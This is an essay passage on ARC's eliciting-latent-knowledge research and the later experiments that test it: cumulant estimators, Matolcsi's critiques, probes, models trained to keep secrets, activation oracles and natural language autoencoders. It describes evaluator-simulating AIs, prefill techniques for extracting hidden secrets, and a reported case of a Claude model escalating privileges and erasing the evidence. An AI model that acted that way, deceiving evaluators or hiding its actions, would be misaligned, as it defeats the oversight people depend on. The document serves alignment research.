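ARC began with problems that have no trained structure. It found mechanistic methods that match sampling for estimating the volume of the intersection of random half-spaces, and on several related problems.

The most complete result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. Wu and colleagues fill the tables with random numbers and estimate the network's average output over random inputs.

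Their method starts from a summary of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The summary consists of cumulants. The first are the averages of the neurons' activations, the second are their variances and covariances, and higher ones describe how groups of three or more neurons vary together. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, all cumulants beyond the second are zero. Activations in a very wide random network are close to Gaussian, so the first few cumulants contain most of the information, and keeping more of them improves accuracy.

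For a network of width n, the two methods need the following time to reach a squared error of order ε²:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Cumulants | n/ε² |

Wu and colleagues prove that the advantage grows with the width of the network, given a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and fairly small errors. They also tested a more common activation function on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Their methods beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, which is encouraging for low-probability estimation.

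These networks are untrained, and the method gets worse as they get deeper. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd therefore opened a public contest in 2026 to improve on it. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes and uses networks with eight hidden layers for the first task. Entrants submit programs, and the one with the lowest error within a fixed amount of computation wins. ARC expects the best programs to avoid sampling entirely but allows any method. One entrant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes a program for 16-layer networks. The program takes three quarters of its estimate from propagation and one quarter from sampling, and this mixture did better than either part alone.

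ARC eventually wants estimates for trained networks. It hopes to start from a good estimate for the random network and correct it at each step of training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the whole plan, which is to watch training, record each new piece of structure as advice, use the advice to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is low enough.

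### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its agenda. With ARC's support, he published three posts in the spring of 2025 on finding explanations, anomaly detection and low-probability estimation. The first, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, contains his most basic objections. He warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking and may misrepresent it. The comments include replies from 2025 and a long one from 2026 by someone who had since returned to ARC.

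Matolcsi's first doubt is about the no-coincidence principle. He and his colleagues looked at many famous theorems and could nearly always find a simple heuristic argument for them, but they found none for the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the conjecture. ARC is therefore committed to the view that it is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. Christiano, who came back as ARC's executive director in 2026, still considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, he points out that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprise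 of this kind.

Matolcsi worries more about what he calls empirical regularities. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the explanation lies in American history, not in the model. ARC has to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But if it accepts brute facts too freely, it could also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", which would explain nothing about whether the model is deceptive. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to accept.

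An ARC researcher first answered that a formal theory of explanations would be useful even without solving this problem. After discussing it with others, he conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the question, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. In its more ambitious 2026 reply, ARC intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and take only facts about the data as given. For example, ARC should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much less often the program wins after losing its queen. In 2025, ARC was willing to accept the value of a queen as a fact without explanation.

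ARC also wants the facts it takes as given to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should never return it. This gives ARC a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what needs explaining. According to the reply, ARC has not yet concentrated on testing whether the rule works.

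A related objection is that an algorithm that looks for the deepest explanation could put its effort in the wrong place. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The algorithm might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the parts of the model that could hide deception. So it has to explain only what the model itself understands, and Matolcsi doubted that this idea makes sense.

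One commenter compared the problem to ordinary training, where a network learns, without being told, which facts to memorize and which to derive from something more general. The commenter suggested that a search for explanations might do the same if it ran in parallel. The response was that training can ignore deception, because deception doesn't affect how well the model predicts, but the search for explanations has to find it.

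The 2026 reply drops the idea of dividing up a budget. ARC now hopes to find a single explanation of a model, about as large as the model, from which the estimator can answer typical questions. The estimator would handle unstructured details, working through as many as time allows. But according to the reply, this change makes the early steps of the plan look much more ambitious.

Matolcsi also considered directing the search by working backwards from catastrophes. ARC would assume that people have a trustworthy detector, such as an older, trusted model with plenty of time to think, that is too slow to run on everything the new model does. It would then explain why the detector rarely raises an alarm, and the explanation would show which parts of the new model matter. But Matolcsi knew of no plan for tracing the alarm back through the detector to those parts, and he didn't think the detector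 brought ARC much closer to a solution.

Another objection is that explaining an AI's success can require facts about the world outside the model. If the AI solves problems with a Python interpreter, the explanation has to include the fact that the interpreter works, and if it searches the internet, some of what is there. ARC answered at the time that the explanation should contain as much as the model knows. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with ARC's insistence on explaining why the AI really succeeds rather than why it believes it will. According to the 2026 reply, ARC would train a separate set of representations to predict the relevant facts about the environment, and would aim to learn at least everything the AI could have learned from its training.

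Some explanations refer to goals. Matolcsi expects food in the shops tomorrow because competent people have the job of putting it there, and he doesn't need to know how they do it. An explanation of the SmartVault can't avoid all such reasoning. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains an honest picture and a faked one equally well. The same difficulty arises if the AI builds another AI or hires people to guard the diamond. The 2026 reply agrees with him about this last case. It says ARC's methods could help an AI align its successors, just as they could help human researchers, but don't guarantee that the AI will succeed.

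Matolcsi also found the scale of the task daunting. Most training consists of predicting the next word in ordinary text, so ARC would have to build an explanation of nearly everything a model can do before anyone knew which parts would matter. If a company kept using a base model from 2024, ARC would have missed its training and might have to ask the company to start training again.

The ARC researcher who made the concession about empirical regularities wrote that three of Matolcsi's objections worried him most: empirical regularities, false alarms in anomaly detection, and tiny probabilities that get lost in the noise in low-probability estimation. In the SmartVault, for example, if the AI protects the diamond with a lock it has never used before, the diamond appears on screen for a new reason, which could trigger an alarm even though the diamond is safe. And an estimate that may be off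 by one in a million can't help decide whether a model fails once in a billion cases or never. The researcher said that Christiano still thought all three problems could be resolved, and that in the short term ARC would work on the narrower goal of a theory of explanations that applies to neural networks.

Matolcsi expected that ARC's work on small networks with simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would avoid the questions that worried him most. The 2026 reply defends starting with these networks, arguing that explaining a network in a purely computational setting is the hard part, and that if ARC fails there, it will no longer be able to blame empirical regularities.

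### Counterexamples after the game

ARC now uses formal conjectures and benchmarks to direct its research. In the original game, people had to judge whether the breaker's story was plausible. An estimation method fails if sampling gives a smaller error for the same computation, which anybody can check by running both. The 2022 contest depended on ARC's rulings, but ARC can rank most entries in the 2026 contest by their scores. It will still judge one of the prizes, and it warns that entrants could cheat its tool for counting computation.

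ARC still uses counterexamples, mostly to correct its conjectures. It added the random question c to the matching sampling principle because π could otherwise contain the answer. It asks for accuracy only on average over these questions, because a single question could encode an arbitrary computer program that π doesn't explain. ARC also intends to watch training while the model's structure is still forming, because training might produce a perfectly scrambled model, whose finished weights would reveal nothing beyond what the model does. *Competing with sampling* describes a model that behaves catastrophically only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Developers can't produce that input because nobody knows the factors, but ARC wants methods that could remove the behaviour anyway.

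All of these would have been good moves for the breaker. But the ELK report's goal was a method that works in every plausible world, while the theorem about random networks concerns the average over all possible weights. The matching sampling principle is still a worst-case claim, since it requires a suitable π for every setting of the weights. To get from the average-case theorem to the worst-case claim, ARC hopes that π can describe a trained network well enough that what remains looks random. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

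The method that works for random networks can fail after a small amount of training. In 2025, ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights had been trained. In the worst case, those weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest, so an estimate that drops them may be badly wrong. ARC found a way to supply the missing information as advice, but was still working out how to add up the resulting terms fast enough to compete with sampling.

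## Experiments on trained models

The breaker's counterexamples concern hypothetical networks. Christiano and colleagues recognized that optimists might be right about real ones. Simple training on questions that people can answer might produce a network that also honestly answers questions they can't, in which case the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe, would never arise. Researchers have since tested parts of this hypothesis on language models.

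Experimenters need the right answers to score a reporter, but ELK matters most where nobody has them. Researchers can therefore only simulate the hard case, either by withholding the answers from training and using them in the test, or by training a model to conceal a fact they chose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure how training generalizes to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it.

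### What a result can settle

Even if a simple reporter answered honestly in every network tested, the strategy would still fail by the worst-case standard, which covers every plausible model. But a dishonest reporter in a real network would show that the case the breaker imagined actually occurs, provided it met the breaker's own conditions. One of these is that the model knew the answer, since otherwise there was nothing to elicit.

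*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the first point more exact with a theorem. It describes training with a causal diagram that includes the AI's answers and the reward it gets for them. In the paper's example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. They have no record of sunshine, so the reward can't depend on it. They can reward correct answers about the temperature, but an AI can earn the highest possible reward either by giving its honest best guess about everything or by giving whatever answer the evaluation would accept.

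Friedl and colleagues call an AI robustly capable if it still does as well as possible when conditions change. They prove that a training strategy with no preference among robustly capable AIs may produce the one that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation in training is correct. So training that gives feedback only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI. An experiment could still produce one this way without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine what happens inside the model, and most of the experiments use such methods.

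### Looking for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), tried to avoid copying human mistakes by using no human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two versions of a yes-or-no question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the model's activations for both and looks for a direction in activation space that gives them confident and opposite scores. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would be good, while 0.5 for both is consistent but not confident, and 0.9 for both is a contradiction.

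Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, recount that on ten varied datasets CCS did better than simply asking the model, but that later work found problems with it. Properties other than truth can also take opposite values for a statement and its negation. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompt and found that CCS could pick out whether a statement agreed with the character instead of whether it was true. Meaningless extra words in the prompt could also mislead it. The ELK report's consistency checks had the same weakness in theory, since a false account can also be consistent.

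Two other projects from 2023 created cases where the truth conflicts with what people would see. Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer wrongly in marked contexts, then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could still recover the right answer. Roger and colleagues built benchmarks for measurement tampering, a problem close to the SmartVault example, in which measurements can indicate success even though the intended outcome never happened. A post that December, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, connected this problem to the more general one of training a strong model with weaker supervision.

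### From easy questions to hard ones

Canavan and colleagues tested the ELK report's baseline strategy, labelling only easy cases, on Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained on text. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder material, such as solutions to school mathematics problems. They compared the probe with CCS and other unsupervised methods, and with prompting the model.

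In one test, each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whatever is most salient to the model, and that the character's agreement is more salient than grammar.

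The methods failed more clearly in a test on political statements. Each statement had one label for whether it was true and another, uncorrelated label for its political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about truth, every method except some that combined many probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the truth labels.

These results are the closest to the breaker's baseline counterexample, because a method meant to track truth tracked something else. But political leaning isn't what a human evaluator would believe about the facts, and the character's opinion was deliberately added to the prompt. The experiments show that easy labels don't reliably single out truth, but not that training favors a model of human belief.

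Easy labels had an advantage when almost all the available examples were safe. Methods had to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random harmless sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. No method that used a training set of 99 or 100 per cent harmless examples scored above 0.75. The easy-question probe, which didn't use that set, scored 0.87 on the model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on the model with 8 billion.

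All the methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues then tried combining easy labels with CCS, and taking a weighted vote among many probes. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. The researchers could see these failures only because they had the answers. If someone used such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, the method could fail without anyone finding out.

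*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar limit with ordinary factual questions. Probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whatever the wording of the prompt. However, on one harder task, even a probe trained on that task scored only about 0.8, compared with nearly 1 on a slightly easier task. Some of the poor transfer may therefore be because the model doesn't represent the answer clearly, in which case the breaker couldn't claim that the model knew the answer.

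### Learning from mistaken people

When labels are imperfect, the human simulator's main advantage is that it predicts people's mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes the task of predicting gender, which models do much better than people. The human labels for this task were perfectly consistent with one another but only 60 per cent accurate on the test set and 53.8 per cent on the training set. Neither giving the model those labels as examples nor a commercial company's standard training brought out its full ability.

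This fits the breaker's account but doesn't establish it. Labels that are wrong almost half the time could reduce a model's accuracy even if it learned nothing about the people who wrote them. A direct test would check whether the trained model makes the same mistakes as those people on the same questions, and whether its activations still contain the right answers. Canavan and colleagues also cite findings that models can imitate human errors in their training data, and that training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The second finding is close to what we would expect from a human simulator, though a model could also become more convincing just by writing better.

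In a test of the unsupervised method, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun but asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in how the model judged poems matched the invented rule. Removing human labels therefore also removes the information about which question people meant to ask.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes keeping imperfect evaluators but telling the model how good each one is. The model would train under many levels of oversight, then answer as if for an ideal evaluator when in use. This resembles the contest entry that trained reporters against a series of increasingly capable evaluators, and ARC's reply would apply here too. The model might learn to satisfy the best evaluator from training and give the same answers when told the evaluator is ideal.

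### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also know the correct answer in advance by training the knowledge into the model themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play the party game Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and the word appears nowhere in its training data or its prompt. Both ordinary prompting and tools that read the model's internals could reveal the word.

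The team's larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used three kinds of secret-keeper:

- Taboo models, built on Gemma 2 9B, with secret words such as "gold" and "moon".
- Models, also built on Gemma 2 9B, that give advice suited to a woman or to a man but deny knowing the user's gender.
- A Llama 3.3 70B model that follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a code for text, and never reveals what it says.

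Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as the original models did when told it. The models therefore met the breaker's condition, that the model knows the answer, unusually well. A smaller language model then played the auditor and tried to guess the secret from one exchange. As a baseline, it saw only the prompt and the response.

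In the harder test, the prompts were direct demands for the secret, and the models usually refused. The most effective technique was to start the model's answer with "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well. These techniques succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the gender and Base64 models. Tools that read activations also beat the baseline on those two models, but by a smaller margin.

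Hardly any method worked on the Taboo models in this test. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to name its word without representing it, so the word is often missing from the activations. They also found that training had suppressed mainly the English word. Writing the start of the model's answer worked considerably better when they asked for the word in another language.

An earlier draft reported much greater success at reading the Taboo models' activations. The models in that draft were trained almost entirely on conversations about the secret, which left unusually obvious traces of it. When the team added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, most of that success disappeared. A planted secret can therefore be much easier to find than one a model picks up during normal training.

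These models are also poor stand-ins for the breaker's predictor. Their secrets are a word, a gender and a short instruction, which the models can already express in human language, so the auditor has to get past a refusal but doesn't have to translate an alien concept. The models conceal these secrets because researchers trained them to, whereas a human simulator gives false answers because training rewarded it for agreeing with people.

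### Models that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which makes it the closest thing yet to the ELK report's reporter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to read and use it as follows:

1. They run the original model on some text and record its activations.
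2. They write a new prompt for the oracle, with a question and a few placeholder symbols.
3. They add the recorded activations, suitably scaled, to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, and the oracle answers in words.

The oracle is again trained with the baseline strategy, using about a million examples with known answers. In training, it answers questions about instructions the original model received, classifies texts, and predicts the words just before or after the recorded ones.

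The oracles generalised to some harder cases. They had not been trained on activations from a secret-keeping model, but they named the Taboo word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. They recovered the Base64 instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. They equalled or beat the best text-only techniques on two of the three kinds of secret.

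Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and then showed the models only a name. Oracles for the freely available models answered about 14 per cent of open-ended questions correctly, up from about 5 per cent before oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent correctly. The models themselves answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly, but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no. Their knowledge may have been too fragile for any method to find reliably, so the low scores are weak evidence that the oracles failed to elicit it.

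An oracle could answer questions successfully without using the model's hidden knowledge. Activations often contain enough information to reconstruct the original text, so the oracle could reconstruct it and then answer as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. It resembles the human simulation described in the eliciting latent knowledge report, since both base their answers only on the visible evidence, but the imagined reader is a language model instead of a person.

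*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) shows that some popular tests can't distinguish an oracle that reads extra information from activations from one that only recovers the input text. On these tests, a model given only the text matched or beat methods that read activations. A high score is like a perfect score on the ELK report's easy questions, which both kinds of reporter would achieve. This result doesn't prove that any particular oracle is only recovering text. The Taboo and invented-people tests are more informative because the answer isn't in the text, and on those tests the oracles seem to read additional information from the activations.

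*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained further on the activations of secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts. This is an actual case in which extra training made a reporter worse at revealing the kind of information its designers wanted.

Users also cannot easily tell when an oracle is guessing. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give confident but wrong answers. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the confidence score an oracle gives when asked separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Forcing the oracle to choose between given answers works better, as does a statistical resampling method.

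### Descriptions that another model must decode

Many of the winning entries in ARC's contest rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI, and researchers have since built something very similar, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error and requires no human labels.

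ARC had warned that such a reporter could hide messages in its answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result by Chalnev that points in this direction. The descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Yet simple probes classified the same activations better than the describing model did. A description can evidently identify an activation without explaining it well, so a good reconstruction doesn't require a good description. This isn't evidence that the descriptions contain a secret code.

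Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much the descriptions reveal. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, for three facts about a text's author or origin: the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They worded each question 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text or an NLA's descriptions of a few activations from the text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

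So the activations contained knowledge that Qwen didn't report when asked, and training without labels brought out some of it, which is a success for the optimists. But the facts were hidden only from Qwen. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 inferred them far more accurately from the text alone, and the experimenters already had the answers.

All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how Qwen solved mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may favor details that help the reconstruction over details useful to an auditor. They note that an NLA could even satisfy its training objective by repeating the original text word for word, which would give the auditor no new information.

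NLAs also make many false claims. To reduce them, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which another language model judged the claims, rewarding those that were verifiably true and penalizing those that were verifiably false. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they used this method throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method also has a familiar problem, which is that the judge can check claims about the text but is least able to verify claims about the model's hidden knowledge. Accuracy on the first kind of claim may therefore not carry over to the second.

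One of their tests measured whether the NLA's descriptions identified the causes of a model's behaviour. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the NLA's description was supposed to show whether the square had misled it. The experimenters could check by removing the square and asking Qwen again. Scores stopped improving early, and changes to the method didn't help. The activations may not contain much information about how Qwen would have answered without the square.

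The Taboo models provide a further check. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on four original models to twelve secret-keeping versions of them, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of text positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. Their method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the secret, which an auditor may not have if the knowledge built up gradually during training.

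Auditors already use NLAs on questions whose answers they don't know. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, and the auditors could compare this with what the model had visibly done. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned a grader, so the auditors had less evidence to check this against. Confidence in such a claim has to come largely from how well the method performed on questions with known answers.

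## How well Lakatos fits, and why the later course is disputed

Experiments can show whether the scenarios the breaker describes happen in practice. To test the comparison with Lakatos, we have to check in the ELK report what each counterexample changed.

Most of the counterexamples led to a specific change in the proposal. A builder who followed Gamma would have surrendered as soon as the human simulator appeared. Christiano and colleagues instead asked what the failed method had assumed. The time penalty, for example, failed because simulating a person might be easy on the training data, so the builder needs data on which simulation is hard.

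### Concepts that came out of the refutations

Lakatos would also expect the failures to produce new concepts. Ontology identification fits this expectation only partly, because the counterexample gave a specific role to a concept that already existed. The builder reached ontology identification by asking what people could do with an alien Bayes net, but researchers had discussed similar problems for about ten years, and Christiano and colleagues claim only to have described the problem, and why it seems hard, more precisely.

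The human simulator is a better example. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski treats it as one member of a large class. Any feedback people use to teach an AI also fits an AI that has learned exactly how they produce that feedback and aims for high marks. Such an AI might seize its reward signal or manipulate its judges. One earlier proposal was to let people give feedback on hypothetical situations, so they could give a low mark to any in which the AI tampers with its reward. Demski replies that the AI might then try to manipulate the people who judge it from a different situation.

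Other researchers have kept the concept too. Friedl and colleagues generalize it to an "evaluation simulator", because the process that grades the answers need not be human. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* still used the distinction between the two reporters in August 2026. Mathematicians likewise kept uniform convergence long after repairing Cauchy's theorem.

### What the builder lacks

Cauchy's proof was already a good argument before anyone found counterexamples. It explained why the formula holds for cubes and pyramids, and most of it survived the counterexamples. The builder, by contrast, usually starts with a hope, such as that translating will be the most natural way to answer questions, and there may be no argument left to repair if that hope fails.

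We can still write the result of a round as a theorem in the Teacher's style. For example, given perfect labels, a complexity penalty favours the direct translator over the human simulator in every world where the translator is the shorter program. This is nearly true by definition, and hardly anyone could use it. To apply the Teacher's theorem to a new solid, we check whether the solid is simple. To apply the theorem about penalties, we would have to know the length of the program needed to translate a particular predictor, and someone who knew that would probably already know a lot about how to translate it. This is the most important difference between the two cases, because it explains why the builder, unlike a mathematician, can't settle for a narrower claim.

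The work on Euler's formula also ended in a more general law. For a closed surface with g tunnels, whose faces are all simply connected, V − E + F = 2 − 2g. The picture frame, a counterexample to the theorem Delta defended, has one tunnel, so its value of 0 fits the new law. Nobody has a comparable law for reporters that would let us calculate how badly a given penalty fails with a given predictor.

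The counterexamples differ as well. Anyone can count the corners of a picture frame, so the pupils argue about whether it is a polyhedron, not whether it exists. The breaker's counterexamples are hypothetical worlds. A hypothetical world can refute a claim about every plausible world, but people first have to agree that it is plausible.

Christiano and colleagues also wrote both the builder's and the breaker's parts. Lakatos wrote all of his pupils' parts too, but many of their positions belonged to real mathematicians who disagreed with each other, and he cites them in his footnotes. The builder and the breaker began as a few colleagues who largely agreed on which objections mattered. In the contest, outsiders could submit proposals, but ARC still decided which counterexamples defeated them.

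Demski thinks the game is to some extent just the ordinary method of philosophy, which is a less flattering comparison. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. In a typical case of this kind, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. Philosophers added conditions to the definition, and others found cases that met the new conditions but did not seem to be knowledge. Sixty years later they still have no agreed definition, so an orderly series of refutations can evidently go on for a long time without approaching a theorem. Like the ELK rounds, this exchange relies on imagined cases and on judgements about what somebody knows.

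Lakatos's account doesn't cover all of mathematics either. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes didn't need a long series of exceptions and repaired lemmas. Lakatos's classroom dialogue is also much tidier than the history behind it. He defended such "rational reconstructions", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought historians should first try to present an episode as a reasonable response to the problem people faced, and look for social or psychological causes where that fails. The ELK report is tidy in the same way, since Christiano had reached ontology identification by another route. Some of the resemblance between the two works therefore comes from how each arranges its material.

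### Three restrictions

Christiano and colleagues leave out questions without a clear answer, mistakes in the labels, and predictors that contain optimizers of their own. These omissions could protect a conjecture, since they all make the builder's task easier, but the builder's strategies still failed. A success would have depended on the restrictions. The refutations don't, because a strategy that fails with perfect labels and clear questions will also fail when the labels contain mistakes and the questions are unclear.

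A method that worked with perfect labels could still have failed completely with flawed ones. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. With perfect evaluations, training may produce one but doesn't have to. The stronger result covers AIs that do as well as possible on the training objective, so a large enough penalty could still outweigh the benefit of copying the mistakes. Even so, assuming perfect labels is an ordinary simplification. Physicists neglect friction to find out whether a machine would work without it, and add it back later. Christiano and colleagues say what they have left out and discuss in an appendix how to deal with it.

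Narrow elicitation looks more like monster-barring, because it limits what counts as a false answer. Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from atoms and puts it on a plate. If someone asks whether it is really a strawberry, neither answer counts against a strategy, since people haven't decided which arrangements of atoms qualify. Delta would approve of this exclusion, but Christiano and colleagues don't simply drop the case. They would ask why the object looks like a strawberry, and the answer "It grew on a strawberry plant" would be clearly false. If the AI made the plant too, people can ask where the plant came from, and continue until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

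Christiano and colleagues also argue that clear questions may be enough. In their proposal, a person uses honest answers about the next day to choose which possible version of herself she would most trust to make decisions. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and after many such steps the last one judges what the AI should do. This assumes that an AI can easily keep people safe while it pursues complicated plans, and that small errors of judgement don't accumulate. If each step had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving good judgement, a thousand steps would have only a 37 per cent chance. They accept this risk because people who grow and change without AI run it too. Narrow elicitation is therefore closer to exception-barring, although they give a reason for their restriction and Beta never explained why convex solids were the ones that mattered. Their reason is itself a conjecture,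 and they didn't test it through proposals and counterexamples.

The omission of learned optimizers is harder to defend. A predictor might contain processes that learn or pursue goals of their own, and Christiano and colleagues tentatively call this one of the two key difficulties of ELK. The other, ontology identification, takes up nearly all of the report. They also say that nobody can separate these difficulties very precisely, and they are sceptical of research that assumes one is solved in order to work on the other, because it could miss important difficulties that fall between the two.

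The clearest case of exception-barring in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is its treatment of learned optimizers. In Lakatos's dialogue, Beta similarly restricts Euler's formula to solids he feels sure about without finding out where the proof failed. The report offers only a rough hope for learned optimizers, which is to combine imitative generalization with a second application of ELK to the optimizer itself. It also predicts that solutions to ELK will carry over to AIs that only pretend to be aligned, since both problems require a penalty that favours an honest system over another with the same training loss.

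### Research programmes

Lakatos's classroom shows how people improve a single conjecture. But in 2022 ARC began to change the question, and Lakatos's later theory of research programmes is more useful for understanding that change. In it he revised the ideas of Karl Popper, whose simplest rule was that scientists should drop a theory once an observation refutes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought the history of science counted against this rule because the rule makes too many scientists look irrational for keeping theories they should have recognized as false.

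In Lakatos's theory, scientists have a hard core of assumptions that they don't give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, nineteenth-century astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. According to Friedl and colleagues, Johann Galle observed that planet, Neptune, in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated position. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

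Lakatos calls a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if people change the belt only to fit facts they already have. The Newtonians made the same move for Uranus and for Mercury, so we have to see what a change leads to before we can tell whether a programme is progressing. Lakatos also gave no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, which limits the practical value of his advice.

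ARC's original hard core was roughly that some method will keep an AI honest no matter how training shapes it, and that people can find this method by reasoning before they have such an AI. Reporters, penalties and heuristic explanations belong to the protective belt. The fit is loose because Lakatos had predictions about nature in mind, while the predictions that the ELK report gives dates for are about ARC's own research. Those predictions could still turn out to be wrong.

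### The dated predictions

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why ELK is hard. By then, the game had produced neither of the outcomes they wanted, since no strategy had survived on paper and nobody had found a test case that defeats every strategy. ARC did have a new approach. It had published its paper on the presumption of independence, and on 16 December Christiano asked in a follow-up post whether people can efficiently explain how models behave.

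Whether this was significant progress depends on how good the new approach is, and people still disagree about that. The prediction failed if it required a promising solution or a clear diagnosis. On a looser reading it was easy to satisfy, because progress towards either a solution or an understanding of the difficulty would count.

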